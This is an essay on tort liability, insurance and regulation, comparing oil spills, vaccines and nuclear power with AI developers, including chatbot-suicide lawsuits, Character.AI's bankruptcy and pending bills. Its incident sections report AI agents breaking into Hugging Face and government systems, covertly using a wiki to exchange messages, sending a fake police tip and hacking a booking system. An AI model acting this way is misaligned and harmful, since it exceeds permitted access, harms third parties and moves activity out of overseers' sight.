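In April 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 workers, and BP's well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. At the time, the liability cap for an offshore well was $75 million, on top of all clean-up costs. BP agreed not to rely on the cap, and in 2014 a federal judge found the company grossly negligent. Its total bill, including fines and clean-up, came to more than $65 billion. BP survived because it was one of the richest companies in the world. A small driller would have gone bankrupt and left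 most of the bill to others.

The case shows that a legislature can cap liability for ordinary accidents without capping it for the worst conduct. It also shows that the threat of huge liability does not always prevent a disaster, though we can't infer from one accident how many others the law prevented. Tanker spills in American waters fell after 1990, but liability may not be the reason, because spills also fell in the rest of the world and the Act required new tankers to have double hulls.

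### Vaccines: compensation without lawsuits

Vaccines posed a different problem, because heavy liability threatened the supply of a product that protects even people who don't take it. In the early 1980s many American parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, which they blamed for brain damage in their children. Several companies stopped making the vaccine, though later research mostly failed to confirm the link. By 1986 one of the remaining manufacturers charged $11.40 a dose and attributed $8 of that to liability.

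Congress responded that year with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. Families now claim from a federal fund and don't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury appears on an official list and began within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. It pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. The money comes from a levy of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. By 2025 the programme had paid out about $5 billion.

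In exchange, manufacturers got strong protection from lawsuits. A family must go through the programme first and can sue only if it rejects the programme's decision or the decision takes too long. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that even then, the family cannot argue that the vaccine should have had a safer design.

The levy gives manufacturers no financial reason to make vaccines safer, because a company with an excellent safety record pays the same per dose as one with a poor record. Trout makes the same criticism of the oil spill fund and concludes that such funds make sense only alongside strict regulation. Vaccines are strictly regulated, since the Food and Drug Administration must approve each one and the government collects reports of side effects.

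In the 1990s the United States switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, so protection from lawsuits did not stop all progress. But Japan had switched in 1981, and nobody knows whether American companies would have moved faster under the threat of lawsuits. There is better evidence that the programme compensates people and has helped keep manufacturers in the market.

### When insurers reduce risk

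Each of these schemes relies on someone other than the injurer to pay, which can make the injurer less careful. In a 2025 study, Trout examines when insurers do enough to outweigh that effect. He works for a company that insures AI products and wants to adapt the nuclear scheme to AI, so he has an interest in the answer, but he includes many cases in which insurers failed. Four conditions seem to matter most.

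Insurers need some idea of how likely losses are, but they can cope with little data if they know what kind of event to expect. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge.

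Trout credits nuclear insurers with good judgment. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But the 1981 study came out two years after Three Mile Island. American reactors had by then run for a combined several hundred years with one such accident, so simple counting would have given a similar estimate.

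American Nuclear Insurers can monitor the plants it insures closely because it has only a few large customers. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and charges more where it finds problems. Its ratings broadly agree with those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which suggests that they reflect real differences in safety.

The best evidence on monitoring comes from petrol stations, whose underground tanks can leak into drinking water. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), whose work Trout cites, studied what happened when Michigan closed a state fund that paid for leaks and left station owners to buy private insurance. Unlike the state fund, insurers charged more for old or poorly protected tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20 percent compared with states that kept their funds. The study has a comparison group, which the nuclear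 and oil spill histories lack, but it covers frequent, modest losses that insurers can price from experience.

Competition between insurers can discourage prevention. An insurer that pays for safety research or teaches a customer to avoid accidents may lose that customer to a cheaper rival. Insurers competing for a new market may also charge too little and wait to see what losses appear. American Nuclear Insurers has no competitors for the liability cover that nuclear operators must buy, so it keeps more of the benefit when accidents become rarer. Mutual insurers have a similar advantage because their customers own them.

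If courts judge negligence by an industry's normal practice, a monopoly insurer can reduce claims by keeping that practice undemanding. Strict liability removes this incentive. It also makes it harder for insurers to save money by helping customers hide evidence of carelessness, as some cyber insurers have done by bringing in lawyers who keep damaging findings secret.

Insurers have little reason to prevent losses that their policies exclude. Most cyber policies exclude some kinds of catastrophe or limit the payout for them. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give much more attention to policies above about $100 million.

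Nuclear insurers only partly meet this condition. After inflation, American Nuclear Insurers offers little more cover than it did in 1957. It would lose $500 million whether an accident caused $1 billion or $200 billion in damage, so it has no financial reason to treat the larger accident as worse.

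## AI developers so far: lawsuits, incidents, insurance and new bills

American AI developers have no scheme like the one for nuclear operators, who must carry insurance and whose liability is limited by law. People harmed by an AI system have to rely on general tort and consumer law, and courts have only begun to decide how it applies.

### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

People suing an AI developer for negligence might argue that it offered a chatbot to children without adequate testing. In a product liability claim, they would argue that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a danger. State laws against deceptive practices cover companies that mislead customers, and state attorneys general can also sue under those laws. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing in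 September that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could both be used to hold AI companies to account.

Product liability applies only to products, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is one. The most important ruling so far came in a case against Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets people chat with imitations of celebrities and fictional characters. Megan Garcia, of Florida, sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide.

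In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also allowed the negligence and deceptive practices claims. She declined to accept, at that early stage, the company's argument that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech. Google remained a defendant because the family alleged that it had contributed to the technology.

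Conway decided only whether the case could succeed if the family's allegations were true. No jury considered whether they were true, because Character.AI agreed in early 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

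OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, sued the company in California for product liability, negligence and unfair business practices. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed that November. By the end of 2025 no court had ruled on whether the company behind a chatbot was liable, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), which is written by lawyers who represent defendants.

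These cases are easier to prove than many future AI cases will be, because each has an identifiable victim and a word-for-word record of the conversations. A patient under anaesthesia has no such record of what the surgeon said. But the families still have to show that the chatbot caused the death of someone who may already have been ill.

### European law from 9 December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market from that date. Free, open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

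The directive requires an injured person to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or data that the person did not use only for work. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced through its own update. The directive does not cap damages.

Claimants have less trouble getting evidence held by a company than in an ordinary lawsuit. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

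A company can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI developers, who often discover new kinds of failure only after release.

Only individuals can claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive, and it doesn't cover purely financial losses. If an AI agent damaged a company's systems, the company would have to rely on national negligence law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, with rules on access to evidence and a presumption that a careless defendant had caused the harm. Governments and the European Parliament never agreed on it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

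### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. CNN reports that it had between $50 million and $100 million in assets when it filed, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

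Character.AI told the court that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it short of cash. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes that filing and summarises 404 Media's report on a sworn statement by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The table converts the 2026 figures to monthly averages.

| Item | Amount per month |
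|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8m |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10m |
| Computing costs, January–August 2026 | $7.0m |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5m |
| Revenue in the best month ever | $5.3m |

In 2026 the company's computing and salaries alone cost about $9.5 million a month. Even with its best monthly revenue, it would have lost more than $4 million a month before paying any lawyers. Lawsuits therefore cannot be the only cause of the bankruptcy, and probably were not the main one. They may have hurt the company beyond its legal bills, though. After families sued, it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and it probably lost users as a result. Employees also left because they doubted the company would survive.

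Character.ai auctioned its assets on 1 December, and two bidders won, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, the brand and the AI models, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them at the end of the month.

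The company is asking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer would normally get the app without the old lawsuits, and people with claims against the company would have to seek payment from the sale money. Secured lenders and the costs of the case are paid first. Injured people usually rank with ordinary suppliers and share what is left in proportion to what each is owed. Bankruptcy also pauses most lawsuits against the company itself.

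Suppose $15 million of the roughly $45 million in cash goes to secured lenders and bankruptcy costs. If suppliers are owed $50 million and injured users another $50 million, the remaining $30 million covers 30% of each claim, so a family with a $5 million claim receives $1.5 million. The real figure could be much higher or lower, depending on how many claims the court accepts and whether the company had liability insurance. Families may also be able to sue solvent defendants such as Google.

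State governments have tried to attach safety conditions to the sale of Character.ai. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 40 states and the District of Columbia objected to the auction rules, but the judge indicated that he would overrule their objections. The company did drop a clause that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. The standard sale contract left out all nine conditions that the states had proposed for users' data (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The company says that no accounts of under-18s will pass to the new owner.

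Much of the company's value had left before the first of these lawsuits. In August 2024 Google rehired Character's two founders and paid to license its technology. The *Wall Street Journal* put the price at $2.7 billion, and much of the money went to Character's shareholders. Garcia sued two months later. There is no sign that the deal was meant to avoid liability, but its effect resembles the one in van ’t Veld and colleagues' model, in which owners take money out of a risky firm before anyone can claim it.

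### AI agents that broke into other systems

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had attacked the data systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models internally and called the incident "unprecedented".

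More incidents followed. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

The victims were a technology company and public bodies, and the known harm was mostly intrusion and the work of responding to it. That makes compensation harder to get than it was for a farmer with dead crops. In negligence cases, American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in, when nobody is injured and no property is damaged. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent chose the target without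 instructions. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody might be held responsible under current law.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when a customer runs the agent, because the developer trained the model but the customer gave it a task and access to tools. Eastland (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents on who should pay or how careful each must be. OpenAI was both developer and user in the Hugging Face case, so this problem does not arise there. A court would still have to decide whether OpenAI's precautions during the test were reasonable, and there is little settled practice to compare them with.

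Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers, so outsiders cannot easily check how soon a developer noticed an attack or how quickly it warned the victim. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not specify a penalty. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

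### The White House's preference for existing law

The Trump administration argues that liability makes new safety rules unnecessary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law. President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

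In Shavell's model, liability alone works if injurers can always pay and victims always sue. The Character.AI bankruptcy suggests that smaller companies may not always be able to pay. The agent incidents suggest that victims may not always sue, because they may not know what happened or may not have a claim that a court would recognise. Ohm is more optimistic about judges' ability to adapt old principles, but he too asked Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

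The administration has added voluntary commitments. On 29 September AI executives signed an accord at the White House that calls for "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding". On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The companies will also choose their own auditors, as Turkish contractors once chose their building inspectors.

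A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it could face a claim for deceptive practices. If most developers adopt the same controls, courts may also come to treat those controls as part of reasonable care.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress from both parties want to go further. None of the proposals below had become law by early December.

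| Proposal | Main provision | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability for AI systems | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Duty of care for developers and deployers | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Government power to order a shutdown | House bill, July 2026 |
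| Senate duty-of-care proposal | Duty to prevent catastrophic risks, and power to block models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents | Introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Liability for agents' harm even after reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act would let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers. They could sue over defective design, failure to warn, a broken promise about the product or an unreasonably dangerous defect, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passed, even if the harm happened earlier. Covering earlier harm would help existing victims, but it could not change how careful developers had been.

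Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, wrote their bill in response to the agent incidents. It would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Accounts of the plan differ on the standard of care. When Hawley announced it, Roll Call described liability for reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. Stanciuc describes the bill as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is closer to negligence. The difference matters because recklessness usually means ignoring a known and serious danger, so it is harder to prove and would leave many careless companies free of liability.

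Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is stricter. It would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore not need to prove what OpenAI should have done differently.

The duty of care that Senate leaders have discussed looks more like safety regulation than liability, despite its name. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh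 requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. According to 凤凰网科技's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, Trump said the government's existing powers were enough, which suggests he would not sign such a bill.

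Time is also short, because any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. The sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models, and notify the state of serious safety incidents. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as a way to gather evidence about risks while government bodies check what companies claim. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.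 New York's takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

Neither California's law nor New York's lets victims sue for a violation. Each state's attorney general enforces its law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. These are small sums for a company that spends billions on computing. Victims can still bring ordinary tort claims, and a developer that ignored its own published plan would have more trouble showing that it had been careful.

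California's definition of a serious incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An incident in which an agent only copies another company's data could fall outside the definition. By contrast, California's separate law on companion chatbots lets people sue if a violation injures them.

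Congress may override some of these laws. The Great American AI Act would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while requiring published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits nationwide. If the final text also displaced general tort law, many injured people would lose their main legal claim.

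### What insurers cover and exclude

Many businesses' ordinary liability insurance covers AI risks without their having asked for it, much as commercial policies once covered terrorism at no extra charge. Insurers have begun to exclude these risks. ISO, which also grades building departments in Florida, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. One of them, W. R. Berkley, had drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI.

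Specialist policies are filling part of the gap, mainly for businesses that use AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent, for example, the policy may pay for the resulting claims. An insurer can test for such a decline before and after it sells the policy, but it has no similar test for whether a new model will help someone build a weapon.

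Frontier developers have found it harder to buy enough cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of private insurance for a single nuclear site. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to pay claims. If they did, no insurer would have money at stake or a reason to inspect their precautions.

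### Signs that lawsuits changed behaviour

Companies have made their chatbots safer after being sued. Character.AI added pop-up messages that direct users to mental health services and then stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued. The timing suggests that lawsuits had some effect, but the companies also faced questions from senators about companion apps, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, and newspaper coverage of the deaths. California passed its companion chatbot law in October 2025, the same month Character.AI announced its restrictions on teenagers.

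Researchers can't easily separate these influences. Studies of malpractice compare doctors in states with different laws, but an AI developer usually releases the same model in all fifty states. If one state made developers strictly liable, they might improve the model for everyone, and a comparison between states would find no effect even though the law had worked. The European directive's effects are hard to measure for a similar reason, because it applies to the whole single market at once and developers sell much the same models elsewhere.

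Confidential settlements hide how much each case cost, so other companies learn little about what carelessness might cost them. Incident counts may also be misleading, because a developer that fears lawsuits might prevent more break-ins or disclose fewer, and either would reduce the number the public hears about.

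## Obstacles to applying these lessons to AI developers

Building inspectors had a written code, anaesthetists had thousands of similar accidents to study, and creditors could take a nineteenth-century banker's house. Most of these conditions don't hold for AI developers. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2024 that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. In a 2026 article, he still defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers, but he now thinks liability is inadequate without regulation because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

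### Harm larger than any company's assets

An engineered pandemic or an attack on a country's power grid could cost trillions of dollars, more than any AI developer could pay. Malpractice insurers can pay because a typical medical error costs them about half a million dollars. A nuclear accident, however, could cost more than a plant's operator could pay. Capping what operators owe and leaving much of accident prevention to a regulator only partly solved that problem.

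Ramakrishnan follows Shavell in arguing that negligence works better than strict liability in this situation. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Society's total cost | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
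|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer would choose the basic one. A negligence rule would do better if courts accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but his numbers don't support that. A developer that takes no precautions expects to lose only $100 million, so under any rule it won't spend $200 million to avoid liability.

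If a catastrophe killed everyone, there would be nobody left to sue. The best solution within tort law is to punish companies for near misses, smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his proposal of this kind fails if the catastrophe comes without warning. Safety regulation doesn't have this weakness, but the regulator has to know what to require.

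### No settled standard of care

A court can compare a surgeon with other surgeons and a builder with the building code. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, says in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) that software developers have no comparable standard, and that this is one reason lawyers have struggled to sue them for negligence.

Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge whether an AI developer was negligent without tracing the calculations inside its model, just as they can find a driver careless without studying the driver's brain. When someone sues a carmaker over a negligent design, the court looks at the company's policies, its decision to sell the car and the car's accident record. A court could likewise look at an AI developer's testing and its reasons for releasing a model. The Raine family, for example, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into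 one week to launch before Google. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

But proving such a claim is expensive. Many outside experts used to work for the large developers and may still own shares in them. Organisations that test models depend on developers for access. A family with a strong case may therefore accept a low settlement or never sue.

Ramakrishnan's solution is a "behavioral malfunction doctrine". Suppose a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, and the child does. Today, a judge might require evidence of the developer's carelessness beyond the chatbot's behaviour before letting a jury decide the case. Under the proposal, that behaviour would be enough evidence to reach the jury, which could still find for the developer. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had taken reasonable care. Courts already infer carelessness from some accidents, such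 as a barrel falling from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself").

Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction could mean behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or behaviour that breaks a clear expectation of safety. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably count, but a plausible but mistaken diagnosis probably would not, so a patient harmed by one would still have to prove carelessness.

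The Hugging Face case also shows why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to product liability. Product liability normally covers only products that a company sells or distributes, while negligence law can cover internal tests like OpenAI's. But negligence law often doesn't cover the purely financial losses these tests cause, so he wants courts to require developers to take care to prevent such losses when a model's behaviour closely resembles fraud, hacking or another serious wrong.

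Weil has objected that developers cannot predict or prevent some failures with current science, so a court could not name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan's reply is a good answer for a model that nobody should have released, but it is less helpful for one that benefits millions of people and occasionally does serious harm.

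The malfunction doctrine would help victims more than it would guide developers. A jury that finds a company careless doesn't have to say what the company should have done, so the next developer may learn little about how much testing is enough. In medicine and construction, professional bodies and code writers worked out what counted as enough care.

### Users, deployers and open models

French building insurance and the American nuclear scheme both pay victims without first establishing who was at fault. No such arrangement exists for AI. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility may be split between the company that made the model, a cloud provider, a business that customised the model and the user who gave it a task. In one Australian case, a user asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked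 the booking system and removed someone else.

Liability is easier to assign in some cases. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results and rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves. Google had both produced and published the summaries, so no one else was responsible for them.

Automatically holding developers liable when customers misuse their models would go too far. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft just because its model taught programming well.

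Even when the developer was careless, the victim must show that the carelessness caused the harm. If a company skipped a month of testing, the victim must show that the tests would have revealed the fault and led the company to fix it. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a missing crew member last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court held the shipping company fully liable.

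Liability is harder to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that anyone can run and change it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can record what users do with it, but nobody keeps such a record for a downloaded copy. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that this difficulty in tracing harm can reward a developer for choosing the riskier way to release a model.

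The online forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that whoever deploys an open model remains liable. That works if the deployer is a solvent business, but not if it is a criminal or someone with no money. Others would hold the developer to the usual duty of care. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares special treatment for open models to the discredited rule that charities could not be sued, and argues that giving something away doesn't excuse carelessness. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, agrees but would protect genuine non-commercial research.

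None of these replies helps a victim who can't identify the model. American courts faced a similar problem with DES, a pregnancy drug that caused cancer in some of the users' daughters. The daughters often could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so some courts divided the damages among the manufacturers by market share. That was reasonable because the pills were essentially the same. Open models differ greatly in what they can do and how well their developers protect them against misuse, so dividing damages by market share would make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones.

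### Few serious accidents and fast-changing models

Anaesthetists learned from claims because the same few accidents kept happening, whereas AI incidents so far are fewer and more varied. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki to exchange messages, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and entered a non-public Australian government health portal. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, and Google has said that Gemini hacked three companies in May.

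A medical malpractice claim takes about six years to settle. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period, and a precaution that would have worked on the old model may be useless on the new one.

Insurers have the same difficulty. They normally sort losses into types and estimate how often each occurs, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* argues that the risks of general-purpose AI are too varied and changeable for this to work well.

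The best reply is to study near misses as well as claims. Nuclear power also had few accidents, yet the lesson from the failure at Davis-Besse could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island if someone had passed it on. Unlike anaesthetists, who cannot repeat a fatal operation, investigators of AI incidents can give the same model the same task hundreds of times, provided that the developer has kept the model and lets them use it. Some lessons may also outlast a single model, since models from three companies got into outside systems during testing.

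### A reason not to look for danger

Lawsuits made many doctors reluctant to discuss mistakes, and the maker of the Grenfell cladding kept quiet about its worst fire tests. Ramakrishnan expects AI developers to be tempted to keep quiet too. If a test reveals a danger, a victim's lawyer can later use the record to show that the model could cause the harm and that the company knew. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages.

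Strict liability would not solve this. Victims would still need evidence that the model had caused the harm, so a company would still have a reason to avoid producing it. Under negligence, testing at least helps a careful company defend itself. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case relies partly on the tests it ran before releasing the model. Whether a company has more reason to test or to avoid testing probably depends on what it expects to find.

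The problem is more serious for AI than for medicines because drug companies must test their products. Much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them, so if a company chooses not to look for risks, everyone else may remain ignorant of them too.

AI developers can take days or months to discover incidents they are responsible for. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). Anthropic seems to have discovered that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications only when it searched old logs months later (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*). Nothing suggests that either company avoided looking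 for fear of lawsuits, but a company that did fear them would have little reason to search its logs more often.

The University of Michigan's hospitals found that they could admit mistakes without paying more, but they already knew roughly what a typical mistake cost. An AI developer that discovers a catastrophic risk doesn't have that reassurance. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate or report harm, but he concludes that the law must also require developers to look for dangers and let independent people check that they do.

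### Foreign rivals and the race between developers

AI developers may be more mobile than builders, as banks and shipowners are. A house in London has to meet the building code that applies there, but Weil warns that strict rules for AI in one country could drive development elsewhere. A foreign developer would still be liable for harm it caused in the country with strict rules, but victims might be unable to collect damages if it had few assets there.

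Even in a small dispute, it can be hard to decide which country's courts and laws apply. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a case that never went ahead, in which an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal.

Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Governments can also refuse to let a company sell its models unless it keeps money or insurance in the country. This gives them some power over foreign developers that want paying customers, but almost none over those that publish their weights for free. Another gap is that government agencies that use AI are often immune from lawsuits.

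Liability is even less useful against the race between AI companies. Suppose one company publishes details of its training methods, a rival catches up, and the leading company then cuts its safety testing to stay ahead. Weil accepts that making the company that published the details pay for any resulting harm would be neither fair nor practical. Safety research has the reverse problem, because rivals can copy a useful discovery and the company that paid for it gets only part of the benefit. Weil suggests subsidies and prizes for such research.

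Liability could even make a race worse. Ramakrishnan describes how a company that expects to go bankrupt may gamble on a risky project. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is about to owe $30 billion for a disaster. If it carries on carefully, victims get the $10 billion and the owners get nothing. If it rushes out a new model, it has a 10 percent chance of earning another $50 billion and a 90 percent chance of losing everything. The gamble raises the owners' expected payoff from zero to $3 billion and cuts the victims' expected compensation from $10 billion to $3 billion. Failing banks have the same incentive, which is one reason regulators can take them over before their money runs out. No regulator has a similar power over AI developers.

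### Executives who do not fear the penalty

Anyone who thinks a disaster is almost impossible will also think they are very unlikely to have to pay for one. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent, a $10 billion penalty has an expected cost of $100 million. For an executive who believes the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is only $100,000, and doubling the penalty adds just another $100,000. Ball makes a related argument that liability does little to prevent extreme risks because managers tend not to think about them.

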